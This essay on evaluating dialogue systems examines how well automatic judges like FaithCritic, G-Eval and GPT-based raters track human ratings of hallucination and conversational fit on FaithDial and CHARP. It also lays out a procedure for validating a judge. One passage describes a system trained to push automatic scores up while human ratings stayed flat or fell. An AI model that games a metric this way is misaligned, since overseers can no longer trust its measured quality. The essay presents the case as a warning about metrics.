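It would be wrong to conclude that G-Eval is better than a human rater because 0.57 is more than 0.49. The human figure compares two individuals, while the metrics face the average of several raters, which is less noisy and easier to predict. If raters agree with one another at a correlation of $r$, an additional rater should correlate with the average of three at about

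$$\frac{3r}{\sqrt{3 + 6r}},$$

which is 0.60 for naturalness and 0.68 for interestingness. By this standard, G-Eval was slightly worse than one more human rater, and ChatEval's group of judges was slightly better. That is a good result for models from 2023, and today's models may well do better.

The test was easier than most current evaluations, however. The small model's replies averaged between 1.9 and 2.1 for naturalness, and the human replies 2.7 and 2.9, so a judge can get a good correlation mainly by telling clumsy machine text from human writing. Replies from current models are almost all fluent, so ranking them requires finer distinctions, which the usual three-point scale can hardly express. In the prompt printed in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), 1 means unnatural, 2 means strange but not entirely unnatural, and 3 means natural. Most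 replies from a current model would presumably get a 3. Comparing replies in pairs, as the CoDe annotators did, avoids this problem.

A metric that works on one dataset may also fail on another. USR's combined score correlated at 0.46 with interestingness on TopicalChat but at only 0.02 on PersonaChat, where speakers talk about invented personal profiles. Mehri and Eskenazi recommend USR for choosing between versions of a system during development, alongside human evaluation, but say nobody should use it to claim that one method is better than another.

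The scores become even less reliable when a system has learned to maximise them. Chawla and colleagues had their system write a short plan for each reply, and a second model revised the plan to improve the automatic scores for attribution and specificity. After nine rounds of revision, the combined automatic score had risen for all three types of plan. Human ratings of specificity fell slightly for all three (from 0.777 to 0.762 for the best type), and the combined human score improved for none. The automatic specificity score was the probability that another dialogue model gave to the reply, a measure that favours short, bland text. In one case, the original reply expressed uncertainty and then said that iguanas "can range in length including their tail". The revised reply left out the uncertainty and just said yes.

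## Checking automatic scores against human ratings

Human ratings are the usual check on an automatic score. FaithDial allows an unusually direct check because it evaluates the same eight models with both FaithCritic and human raters. The two methods give similar hallucination rates for models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, but for models trained on FaithDial, the rates from human raters are roughly 4 to 14 times as high as those from FaithCritic.

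### How people rated the replies

Three people rated each of 200 test replies per model, or 1,600 replies in all. For each reply, they answered these questions:

1. Is the reply understandable without the snippet? If not, the raters treated it as too vague or garbled to check.
2. Does the snippet support the reply? If not, the raters marked it as a hallucination or as generic.
3. If the snippet supports it, how cooperative, engaging and abstractive is the reply, on a scale from 1 to 4?

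The first two questions come from the AIS framework ("Attributable to Identified Sources"), which Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues built around their "According to P, s" test. Asking about clarity first makes sense because a rater who sees a vague reply next to the snippet can easily read the snippet's meaning into it. The form has no separate label for partial hallucinations, so a reply with one unsupported remark counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

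The raters could understand between 93% and 97% of each model's replies on their own. One of these figures is 93.2%, which would be 186.4 of the 200 replies, so the percentages probably average the three raters' votes rather than count one verdict per reply.

Dziri and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.75 and 0.92 for the seven qualities they measured, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is high, but it only shows that these raters applied the same standard, and another team might apply a different one. The three students who relabelled 227 turns for Lewis and colleagues agreed well with one another (an alpha of 0.83 on individual claims) but often disagreed with the original labels.

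| Original label | Students: unsupported | Students: supported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 137 | 8 |
| Supported | 52 | 30 |

These counts give a kappa of only 0.35 between the two sets of human labels. A judge that matched one team's labels perfectly would therefore score only 0.35 against the other's. The sample deliberately included extra abstentions and contradictions, so the two teams may disagree less on ordinary replies.

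### FaithCritic's rates beside the human rates

The table shows the share of replies that FaithCritic flagged and the share in which people found a hallucination. Loss truncation skips the training examples that a model predicts worst, since many of them contain hallucinations. InfoNCE adds training in telling faithful replies from hallucinated ones.

| Training data | Model | FaithCritic (%) | Human raters (%) | Highest possible sensitivity (%) |
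|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5 | 46.5 | 55.8 | 83 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5-CTRL | 45.2 | 44.2 | 100 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | T5, loss truncation | 41.4 | 42.5 | 97 |
| FaithDial | T5 | 4.3 | 23.2 | 19 |
| Both in turn | T5 | 2.0 | 20.9 | 10 |
| FaithDial | T5-CTRL | 5.7 | 20.8 | 27 |
| FaithDial | T5, loss truncation | 4.0 | 24.2 | 17 |
| FaithDial | T5-InfoNCE | 1.4 | 19.9 | 7 |

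(The human evaluation labels the fifth model "T5-WoW", which presumably means T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and then on FaithDial.)

The last column is calculated from the other two. If a judge flags a share $p$ of the replies and a share $b$ are hallucinated, it can catch at most $p/b$ of the hallucinations, even if every flag is correct. For T5 trained on FaithDial, that limit is 4.3/23.2, or 19%. The human rate has a margin of error of about 6 points, but even if the true rate were 17%, FaithCritic could have caught at most a quarter of the hallucinations. This limit is a better guide to its sensitivity on such replies than its published accuracy of 86.5%.

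FaithCritic misses some hallucinations, so it overstates the benefit of training on FaithDial. Switching T5's training data from Wizard of Wikipedia to FaithDial reduced hallucinations by 91% according to FaithCritic, but by a smaller, still large 58% according to human ratings.

Ghaddar and colleagues found that FaithCritic also flagged only 0.4% of FaithDial's own reference replies in the test set, or about 14 of 3,539. In Dziri and colleagues' quality check, human raters found hallucinations in 5.6% of edited replies, which would be about 200 in the test set. The raters may have judged a different version of the edits, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

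The similar rates for models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia are weaker evidence for FaithCritic than they seem, because a judge can make many errors in both directions and still get the overall rate right if they cancel out. For T5-CTRL, a judge with 75% sensitivity and 78% specificity would produce about the same rate as one that made almost no errors. FaithCritic also largely missed the improvement from T5 to T5-CTRL, which was 11.6 points in the human ratings but only 1.3 points in FaithCritic's.

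### Did FaithCritic learn the editors' style?

One possible reason for the misses is that FaithCritic partly learned to recognise the writing style of FaithDial's ten editors, since they wrote about 80% of its faithful training examples and none of its hallucinated ones. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

Suppose a classifier ignored the snippet and labeled every edited reply faithful and every original reply hallucinated. In data like FaithCritic's, it would be wrong only about the faithful originals, roughly 3,800 out of 32,500. Its accuracy would be about 88%, slightly higher than FaithCritic's 86.5%. Test accuracy therefore can't show that FaithCritic compares replies with snippets.

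Results from three other datasets show that FaithCritic does more than recognise style. On each one, Dziri and colleagues compared T5 trained on that dataset with T5 trained on FaithDial.

| Test data | Training data | FaithCritic (%) | Human raters (%) | Token F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 95.0 | 71.4 | 6.6 |
| TopicalChat | FaithDial | 59.3 | 41.0 | 12.5 |
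| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5 | 68.4 | 1.9 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 21.8 | 48.4 | 17.1 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 57.9 | 48.0 | 59.6 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | 7.7 | 24.2 | 57.4 |

On TopicalChat, FaithCritic flagged 59.3% of replies from a model trained on FaithDial, well above the 41.0% that human raters flagged. The model presumably kept its FaithDial phrasing when answering from this new source, so FaithCritic probably does not pass replies simply because they are written in that style.

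Another explanation, from Ghaddar and colleagues, is that FaithCritic reacts too strongly to shared words. They compared Llama-2-7B trained on FaithDial with the same model given only three worked examples. FaithCritic flagged 2.0% of the trained model's replies and 72.9% of the replies written with three examples, while BERTScore, which they used to measure the similarity between reply and snippet, was only 13.6 points lower with three examples. This comparison proves little, because an invented name or date can make a reply unfaithful while hardly changing its BERTScore. Better evidence comes from their annotators, who noted that two stronger models, Mixtral and ChatGPT, often expressed the snippet's meaning in different words. FaithCritic flagged 29.1% of Mixtral's replies to FaithDial conversations and 55.2% of ChatGPT's.

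Sensitivity to shared words would explain the high rate on TopicalChat, where replies overlap little with the long sources, but not the main result. On FaithDial's test set, replies from T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia share slightly more words with the snippet than replies from T5 trained on FaithDial (token F1 of 61.7 against 59.2), yet FaithCritic flags them about eleven times as often.

The kind of error probably matters too. About half of the hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia are personal disclosures, such as a love of surfing, which a classifier can often spot without the snippet. Models trained on FaithDial learn to say that they are bots instead, so small distortions of the snippet probably make up more of their remaining errors. FaithCritic may have learned to classify these distortions as faithful, because some edited replies in its training data contain them but are labelled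 faithful.

The human raters may also have been strict. Ghaddar and colleagues' annotators found almost no added information in responses from three other models trained on FaithDial, although they used different questions and test conversations.

The style explanation is therefore plausible but incomplete. To test it, an evaluator could change one name or date in each of 100 edited replies and 100 faithful originals with similar word overlap. If FaithCritic detected far more of the errors in the originals, the editors' style would be at least partly responsible for the missed errors. If it missed about as many in both groups, the problem would be the kind of error.

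### Two judges on the same replies

Yang and colleagues scored the replies in their decoding study with both F-Critic and H-Judge. For Llama-2-7B with greedy decoding on FaithDial, F-Critic was 28.5 and H-Judge 86.9. Because F-Critic is an average score and H-Judge is a share of replies, the 58-point gap implies only a minimum for how often the two metrics disagree.

If the average score is 0.285, at most 57% of the replies can score 0.5 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 0.285. With a cut-off of 0.5, FaithCritic would therefore flag at least 43% of the replies. H-Judge flagged 13.1%, so the two would disagree on at least 30% of them. The disagreement is probably nearer 60%, because a classifier's scores tend to be close to 0 or 1. The 72.9% that Ghaddar and colleagues measured for a similarly prompted Llama-2-7B supports this, since it is close to the 71.5% that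 FaithCritic would flag if every score were 0 or 1.

Despite this, the two judges rank decoding methods almost identically. The table gives the ranks of all eleven methods on FaithDial, from least to most faithful.

| Method | F-Critic rank | H-Judge rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Nucleus | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Factual-nucleus | 4 | 4 | 0 |
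| Greedy | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Contrastive search | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Beam search | 7 | 9 | −2 |
| DoLa | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| FECS | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| CAD | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| CoDe | 11 | 11 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so Spearman's correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{11 \times 120} \approx 0.96.$$

The same calculation gives 0.97 on HalluDial, and 0.97 and 0.95 on the two parts of Wizard of Wikipedia's test data.

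The judges agree less about which model is more faithful. These are the scores of six models with greedy decoding.

| Model | F-Critic | H-Judge | F-Critic rank | H-Judge rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 21.8 | 89.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.5 | 86.9 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 36.0 | 91.2 | 3 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 36.6 | 91.9 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 38.7 | 90.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 92.2 | 6 | 6 |

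The squared differences again add up to 8, but with six models the correlation is $1 - 48/210 \approx 0.77$. With so few models, the difference between 0.77 and 0.96 could be due to chance. The correlation is also 0.77 with top-k sampling and with CAD, but 0.94 with CoDe.

Whether Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B appears more faithful depends on the judge. F-Critic rates Llama-2-7B higher with all four decoding methods that Yang and colleagues tried on both models, while H-Judge rates Mistral-7B higher with all four. With top-k sampling, for example, Llama-2-7B leads by 5.0 points on F-Critic and trails by 11.7 on H-Judge.

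Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, found a similar pattern with 37 models and five decoding methods. On FaithDial, both FaithCritic and a judge based on GPT-4o-mini showed a significant effect of the decoding method. The GPT judge also showed a significant effect of model size, but FaithCritic didn't (p = 0.289). The GPT judge can't reliably settle this disagreement, because its prompt for FaithDial mainly compares the reply with the reference reply. A reply that contains everything in the reference and adds more counts as hallucinated, even if the addition comes from the snippet.

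### What a good ranking allows

Judges are more likely to agree about decoding methods than about models. Replies from the same model have much the same style whichever decoding method is used, so a judge's error rates should be similar for each method, but they can differ a lot between models.

It is therefore reasonable to use an automatic judge to compare versions of one system if they write in similar ways. Training on new data often changes how a system writes a lot. For example, T5 trained on Wizard of Wikipedia and T5 trained on FaithDial start as the same model, but FaithCritic's error rates on their replies are very different.

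Even close agreement between judges doesn't prove that a ranking is right, because the judges may share a bias. In the decoding study, H-Judge's ranking also correlates at 0.998 with the ranking by K-BP, which measures only how similar a reply is to the snippet. The methods that stay closest to the snippet may be the most faithful, but the scores would look the same if both judges gave copied text higher scores.

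Kulkarni and colleagues found a more extreme case on the CMU-DoG and TopicalChat parts of BEGIN, where most replies are hallucinated. K-BP and a trained consistency scorer were right about mostly the same replies, with an overlap of more than 80%. But at the cut-offs the researchers chose, both labelled every reply as a hallucination.

The comparison with human labels shows how much a judge's performance depends on the data. The metric is weighted F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores weighted by class size. Random guessing would score between 0.50 and 0.56.

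| Data | FaithCritic | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| BEGIN, CMU-DoG | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| BEGIN, TopicalChat | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.53 | 0.66 |

FaithCritic beats the GPT judge on the data most like its own training set, but does no better than guessing on HaluEval's dialogues.

None of this supports quoting a judge's output as a system's hallucination rate. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes correlation with human judgement as a common way to validate new metrics. But correlation measures only whether scores rise and fall together. A judge that detected exactly a fifth of every system's hallucinations, with no false alarms, would produce rates that correlated perfectly with the human rates but were only a fifth as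 high. FaithCritic's rate for T5 trained on FaithDial was 4.3%, also about a fifth of the human count of 23.2%.

### How to validate a judge

Reporting a hallucination rate requires human labels for replies from each system. The following procedure estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the system's true hallucination rate.

1. Write down what counts as a hallucination. The rules should cover opinions, remarks about being a bot, and facts that only the conversation supports, since these often divide annotators.
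2. Fix the judge's prompt and cut-off, then run it on every reply from every system.
3. For each system, draw one random sample from the replies the judge flagged and another from those it passed.
4. Mix the samples and hide the judge's verdict and the name of the system. Have at least two people label each reply independently, and a third settle disagreements.
5. Calculate the results separately for each system, and give each figure with an interval.

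The passed replies are essential, because only they can reveal what the judge missed. The calculation also has to account for how common flagged and passed replies are. Write $p$ for the share of all replies that the judge flags, $q_1$ for the share of hallucinations in the flagged sample and $q_0$ for the share in the passed sample. The hallucination rate $b$, sensitivity $s$ and specificity $c$ are then

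$$b = p q_1 + (1-p) q_0, \qquad s = \frac{p q_1}{b}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-p)(1-q_0)}{1-b}.$$

Suppose a judge flags 10% of system A's replies and 5% of system B's, and people label 100 flagged and 200 passed replies from each system. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged by the judge | 10% | 5% |
| Hallucinations in 100 flagged replies | 80 | 60 |
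| Hallucinations in 200 passed replies | 20 | 40 |
| Estimated hallucination rate | 17% (13% to 21%) | 22% (17% to 27%) |
| Sensitivity | 47% (37% to 58%) | 14% (10% to 18%) |
| Specificity | 97.6% (96.5% to 98.4%) | 97.4% (96.7% to 98.0%) |

For system A, the hallucination rate is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.17, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.08/0.17, or 47%. Calculating sensitivity directly from the labelled replies would overestimate it at 80%, since the judge flagged 80 of the 100 hallucinations in the sample. The estimate is too high because flagged replies make up a third of the sample but only a tenth of the system's output.

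With $n_1$ flagged and $n_0$ passed replies in the samples, the standard error of the hallucination rate is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p^2 q_1 (1-q_1)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-p)^2 q_0 (1-q_0)}{n_0}},$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. For system A, that is 3.8 percentage points. For sensitivity, it is better to calculate the interval for the log-odds, $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and convert the ends back to percentages, so that the interval can't go below 0% or above 100%. The standard error of the log-odds is

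$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q_1}{n_1 q_1} + \frac{1-q_0}{n_0 q_0}}.$$

The formula for specificity is the same with $q_1$ and $1-q_1$ exchanged, and likewise $q_0$ and $1-q_0$.

These formulas treat replies as independent. If the samples contain several replies from the same conversation, the evaluator should instead draw whole conversations at random with replacement from the labelled data, repeat the draw and the calculation a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results.

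By the judge's count, system B hallucinates half as often as system A, a difference of 5 points. By the human labels, B's rate is 5 points higher than A's, with an interval from about 1.5 points lower to 11.5 points higher. The labels don't show that A is better, but they rule out the judge's 5-point advantage for B. If the evaluator had measured the judge's sensitivity on A alone and used it to correct B's score, B's corrected hallucination rate would have been far too low.

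A judge can do better than this. In Lewis and colleagues' counts for individual claims, GPT-5, used in VISTA, caught 411 of the 470 claims that the students had not marked as verifiable (87%) and passed 385 of the 418 that they had marked (92%). Llama-3.1-70B caught only 59% but passed 96%, so it would look better than GPT-5 to someone who checked only for false alarms.

The best way to choose replies for labelling depends on the purpose. For system B, 300 replies drawn at random would have given a slightly narrower interval for the hallucination rate (4.7 points on each side instead of 5.3), because the judge's flags are so uninformative. Sampling by verdict is better for studying the flags themselves, since a random sample of 300 would contain only about 15 flagged replies. Most of the uncertainty about the hallucination rate comes from the passed replies, so extra labels should usually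 go to those.

The judge may have missed some hallucinations even if a sample of the replies it passed contains none. The standard error formula wrongly gives zero uncertainty for such a sample. With 0 hallucinations in 200 passed replies, the true share could still be about 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size. In that case, if the judge had flagged only 1% of the system's replies, it could have missed more than half of the hallucinations.

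## Testing whether a reply fits the conversation

FaithCritic, token F1, K-BP and plain entailment classifiers compare a reply with the snippet and ignore the conversation. Suppose a seeker is talking about cupcakes and asks for the most popular topping, and the wizard replies that pizza's most popular topping is pepperoni. If the snippet contains that fact, these scorers would probably accept the reply, even though the question was about cupcakes.

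If a score $f(K,u)$ depends only on the snippet $K$ and the reply $u$, the highest-scoring reply for a given snippet is the same whatever the seeker has just said. A system can therefore learn to maximise the score without using the conversation.

Giving a judge the conversation does not solve this if its instructions don't cover whether the reply fits the conversation. The judge prompts of Luo and colleagues and Ali and colleagues, and the VISTA method of Lewis and colleagues, let earlier turns support a claim. But none includes a check that the reply answers the question, so the pepperoni reply would pass all three.

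### Removing the conversation

Ghaddar and colleagues tested how much FaithDial's metrics depend on the conversation history. They used GODEL-base, a variant of T5 with extra training on dialogue, and trained it on FaithDial with the full history. They then had it reply to the test set with only the last few turns or only the snippet.

| History at test time | Flagged by FaithCritic (%) | BERTScore with the snippet | BERTScore with the reference | BLEU with the reference |
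|---|---|---|---|---|
| All turns | 0.3 | 80.5 | 70.2 | 15.5 |
| Last three turns | 0.4 | 79.9 | 69.9 | 15.3 |
| Last two turns | 0.3 | 80.6 | 69.9 | 15.1 |
| Last turn | 0.3 | 81.1 | 69.4 | 14.3 |
| None | 0.0 | 82.1 | 66.6 | 13.1 |

Without any history, the model has no access to what the seeker asked, yet both faithfulness scores improve. A rate of 0.0% means FaithCritic flagged at most one of the 3,539 replies. Similarity to the reference replies falls slightly, because each reference was written in response to a particular conversation.

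Ghaddar and colleagues also trained a version that never saw any history. Tested without history, it again had a FaithCritic rate of 0.0%, and its BERTScore with the snippet was the highest in the experiment (83.9). Its BERTScore with the reference was 67.1, only 3.1 points below that of the model with the full conversation. (The paper's text says that this version was 0.5 points worse on that measure than the original model without history, but the table shows it 0.5 points better.)

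Removing the last turn lowered the BERTScore with the reference by 2.8 points, so Ghaddar and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the model ignores the whole history during both training and testing. Their results for older turns could also arise because FaithDial's replies rarely depend on those turns. Workers had to present the snippet even when it did not answer the question, so restating it nearly always gives something close to the stored reply. A model that restates the snippet has learned an artefact of the training data, meaning a regularity that comes from how people built the dataset rather than from the task. The experiment cannot show whether the model would use the history if the replies depended on it.

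### How CHARP makes the conversation matter

Ghaddar and colleagues built CHARP, a test set in which the right reply depends on what the seeker has said. Their annotators edited 1,080 examples from FaithDial's validation set and wrote two versions of each, 2,160 in all. The versions differ only in the seeker's last turn. In the easy version, that turn makes sense on its own, while in the hard version the system also needs information from earlier in the conversation to reply correctly.

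The annotators followed these rules:

- The snippet has at most 30 words and usually contains two facts, one that the seeker needs and one that serves as a distraction.
- The last turn asks for one specific piece of information.
- The snippet supports only one valid reply.
- The reference reply stays close to the snippet's wording.
- The history changes as little as possible.

The reasoning is deliberately simple. A system may have to work out what "my favourite colour" refers to, or know that Paris is in France or that a pie is a pastry. Even so, annotators completed only about eight examples an hour.

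In one example, the seeker mentions early on that her sister is a baker for Ladurée in France, where the original conversation said only that the sister was a baker. Some turns later, the seeker wonders whether her sister could work in a different country with good opportunities for bakers. The easy version adds "other than France". According to the snippet, France has 34,000 bakeries, and Germany, where bread is also an important food, has about 10,000.

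The reference reply suggests Germany and gives the reasons. FLAN-base, another T5 variant trained on FaithDial, gave only the facts about Germany in the easy version. In the hard version, it listed the bakeries in both Germany and France. The snippet supports every claim in that reply, but the information about France doesn't help someone who already works there.

### Human ratings against automatic scores

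Ghaddar and colleagues had people sort each reply into one of seven categories. On the hard version, GODEL-base answered properly in 13% of 1,080 cases. FaithCritic flagged 0.6% of GODEL-base's replies.

Scores based on the reference reply did not reveal the problem either. GODEL-base had a BLEU of 18.7 on hard CHARP and 14.5 on the FaithDial examples that annotators used to make it. CHARP's reference replies copy more of the snippet's wording, so a reply that recites the snippet shares more phrases with them, even if it also recites the wrong fact.

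FaithCritic flagged 16.0% of CHARP's reference replies, which are the correct answers, about 27 times its rate for GODEL-base on the hard version. The bakery example suggests why, since the snippet doesn't say that anyone could move to Germany, and nobody can tell who "she" is without the conversation. FaithDial's definition doesn't count the conversation as support, so a strict human annotator might also reject the suggestion. Some of these flags may therefore come from the definition rather than from classifier errors. An evaluator who relied on FaithCritic would still prefer the recited snippets to the correct answers.

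The table gives the human ratings for six systems, with the easy version before the slash and the hard version after it. Three systems were fine-tuned (trained further) on FaithDial, and the other three used only a prompt with three worked examples. All six are old models, and the ratings are useful here mainly for checking the scorers.

| Human rating (%, easy / hard) | FLAN-base, fine-tuned | GODEL-base, fine-tuned | Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | Llama-2-7B, prompted | Mixtral, prompted | ChatGPT, prompted |
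|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers properly | 23 / 10 | 21 / 13 | 36 / 27 | 26 / 13 | 71 / 64 | 66 / 56 |
| Answers, but adds information from outside the snippet | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 34 / 37 | 18 / 14 | 18 / 13 |
| Restates the whole snippet, including the irrelevant part | 49 / 49 | 34 / 36 | 32 / 35 | 12 / 9 | 4 / 7 | 3 / 6 |
| Says it doesn't know, then restates some or all of the snippet | 3 / 14 | 7 / 12 | 7 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |
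| Restates only an irrelevant part | 20 / 20 | 32 / 31 | 20 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| Fuses the facts into something wrong | 4 / 7 | 6 / 7 | 4 / 5 | 7 / 9 | 4 / 9 | 5 / 9 |
| Wrong in another way | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 21 / 32 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 12 |

The replies to CHARP's cupcake question illustrate several of these categories. According to the snippet, pepperoni is the most popular pizza topping, and cupcakes usually have chocolate icing and sprinkles. FLAN-base gave both facts, and GODEL-base gave only the one about pizza. The fine-tuned Llama-2-7B replied that it couldn't say, but that pizza's most popular topping is pepperoni. All three prompted models answered with icing and sprinkles.

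Most of the fine-tuned models' errors are not hallucinations. For GODEL-base on the hard version, 79% of replies restated some or all of the snippet without properly answering, and FaithCritic correctly classed these as faithful. Another 8% added information, fused the facts or were wrong in another way. FaithCritic flagged only 0.6% of all replies, so it could have caught at most about one in thirteen of that 8%, which makes it a poor detector of fused facts too.

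"Answers properly" is also a demanding standard. It excludes replies that restate the whole snippet and replies that answer but add information, though both contain the answer. Someone who asked about cupcakes and got the whole snippet would find the pizza fact odd, but would still learn about the sprinkles. If these replies are counted too, the share containing the answer on the hard version is 50% for GODEL-base, 62% for the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, 59% for the prompted Llama-2-7B and 85% for Mixtral.

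### What fine-tuning on FaithDial changed

Llama-2-7B is the only model tested both with and without fine-tuning, so it provides the best evidence about the effect of FaithDial's training data. On the hard version, the fine-tuned model restated the whole snippet or only an irrelevant part in 54% of its replies, compared with 9% for the prompted model. Training on FaithDial evidently taught the model to recite the snippet, which is unsurprising because the training examples gave it little practice at leaving out irrelevant facts.

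Comparing the two versions of CHARP doesn't show that this training makes models worse at using earlier turns, though Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that models lose the ability to take account of the conversation after it. Moving the needed information out of the last turn lowered the share of proper answers by 9 points for the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, 13 for the prompted one, 7 for Mixtral and 10 for ChatGPT. The fine-tuned models' main problem was already present on the easy version, where they answered properly in only 21% to 36% of cases even though the last question was enough to pick the right fact.

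The fine-tuned models' replies did depend partly on the last question. On the hard version, the models gave "I don't know" replies 5 to 11 points more often, which accounts for most of their loss in proper answers. They apparently used the question to decide whether the snippet was relevant, and followed FaithDial's rule for unanswerable questions when the snippet's connection to the conversation lay in an earlier turn.

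A fairer test of the training data would compare Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on FaithDial with the same model fine-tuned on FaithDial plus snippets with distracting facts. If the second model recited much less and used earlier turns just as well, the artefact would come from a lack of such examples in the training data rather than a lasting loss of ability.

### Does FaithCritic overstate hallucination in prompted models?

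Ghaddar and colleagues consider the high rates at which FaithCritic flags replies from Mixtral and ChatGPT misleading, because these models often paraphrase the snippet. In one of their examples, a seeker plans to paint a new car salmon. ChatGPT called salmon a great choice and then brought up the distracting fact, about Michelangelo. The raters accepted this reply, but FaithCritic flagged it. Ghaddar and colleagues think it did so mainly because the snippet doesn't mention painting a car.

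The ratings on CHARP can be used to test the claim. Three categories cover replies that the snippet would not support: those that add information, combine facts incorrectly, or are wrong in another way. The last category includes contradictory and empty replies as well as severe hallucinations, so the table gives the total with and without it.

| Prompted model | CHARP version | Flagged by FaithCritic (%) | All three categories (%) | Added or fused only (%) |
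|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Easy | 51.6 | 62 | 41 |
| Llama-2-7B | Hard | 54.0 | 78 | 46 |
| Mixtral | Easy | 16.6 | 24 | 22 |
| Mixtral | Hard | 16.3 | 27 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | Easy | 21.8 | 29 | 23 |
| ChatGPT | Hard | 22.8 | 34 | 22 |

FaithCritic's rate is below the three-category total in all six cases. Even if the total leaves out the mixed category, the rate is clearly too high only for Llama-2-7B, and many of that model's mixed-category replies probably were hallucinations. The claim is therefore wrong, or at least unproven, for overall rates on CHARP. It could still hold for ordinary FaithDial conversations, but Ghaddar and colleagues do not report human ratings by category for those.

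FaithCritic can produce a similar total while flagging the wrong replies. For ChatGPT on the easy version, totals of 21.8% and 29% could occur with very different levels of agreement about which replies to flag.

| Possible overlap | Bad replies caught (%) | Flags that are correct (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag is correct | 75 | 100 | 0.81 |
| Flags are unrelated to the human ratings | 22 | 29 | 0.00 |
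| Every flag is wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.33 |

FaithCritic could thus be wrongly flagging many good paraphrases, as Ghaddar and colleagues suspect, while missing even more real errors. Checking this would require counting how many replies in each human category FaithCritic flagged. Ghaddar and colleagues had both the human and FaithCritic verdicts for the same replies, but published only the totals.

### A judge with a checklist

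Ghaddar and colleagues also used GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, to judge whether replies fit the conversation. It received the whole conversation, the snippet and the system's reply, and chose among the same seven categories as the human raters. The prompt included two worked examples for each category.

For the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, the judge agreed with the human ratings at a kappa of 0.89 on the easy version and 0.88 on the hard one, though the appendix swaps these two figures. Across all six systems, kappa ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. When three people rated the same replies to a sample of 64 examples, their agreement with one another was between 0.88 and 0.97, so the judge came close to human consistency.

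It was good at recognising proper answers, added information and recited snippets, but tended to confuse claims of ignorance and fused facts with replies that were wrong in another way. This does not affect the share of proper answers, since all of these count as errors, but it could distort a hallucination rate, because a needless "I don't know" could end up in the same category as an invented fact.

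The more important limitation is that the judge was also given the reference reply, and its instructions defined most categories by whether the system's reply matched that reference. Since CHARP has only one valid answer per question, GPT-4-turbo could have identified a proper answer by comparing two short texts, without working out what the conversation required. The high kappa therefore shows that a judge can apply the checklist when it has the answer. Deployed systems and most new test conversations have no reference replies. Running the same judge without the reference would show how much its judgments depended on it.

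### Later work on fit

*CHARPEVAL* (2025) avoids the need for a judge by turning CHARP into a multiple-choice test. The model must choose the right reply from six, five of which are human-written distractors, so guessing would score about 17%. Open-weight models did poorly, which the study attributes to difficulty in connecting information from separate parts of the input. The test can't measure how often a system recites irrelevant facts in its own replies, because the system chooses a reply instead of writing one.

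Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) had people rate replies that systems wrote themselves in *MTRAG*, a benchmark of conversations based on retrieved documents. Appropriateness was rated separately from faithfulness, naturalness and completeness. On a scale of 1 to 4, GPT-4o scored 3.8 for appropriateness, the same as the reference answers, but only 3.5 for faithfulness. The models fine-tuned on FaithDial showed the opposite pattern, rarely inventing anything but often failing to answer.

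Automatic scores for fit matched human ratings less closely than those for faithfulness did. None had a correlation above 0.49 with human ratings of appropriateness, while the best correlation for faithfulness was 0.69. This may be partly because nearly all the replies were appropriate, which leaves little variation to predict. A faithfulness score from the RAGAS toolkit had a correlation of only 0.01 with how often people preferred a reply overall.

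RAGAS also has an answer relevance metric that needs no reference. A language model reads the reply and writes the question it seems to answer, and the metric compares this with the real question. Katsis and colleagues found that this works badly in conversation, where the metric's correlation with people's preferences was −0.03. If someone has asked about Apple's chief executive and then types "its address?", the model will read a correct reply and write a full question about Apple's address, which doesn't look much like what the user typed. Rewriting the user's question as a complete one before the comparison might fix this.

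Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues (2026) report in *MTRAG-UN* that 45.7% of the questions in their retrieval tests depended on earlier turns, up from 17.7% in MTRAG. They also added questions that are too vague to answer, where a good reply asks what the user means. A separate judge checks whether the reply does this, and it judged 77 of 80 replies correctly.

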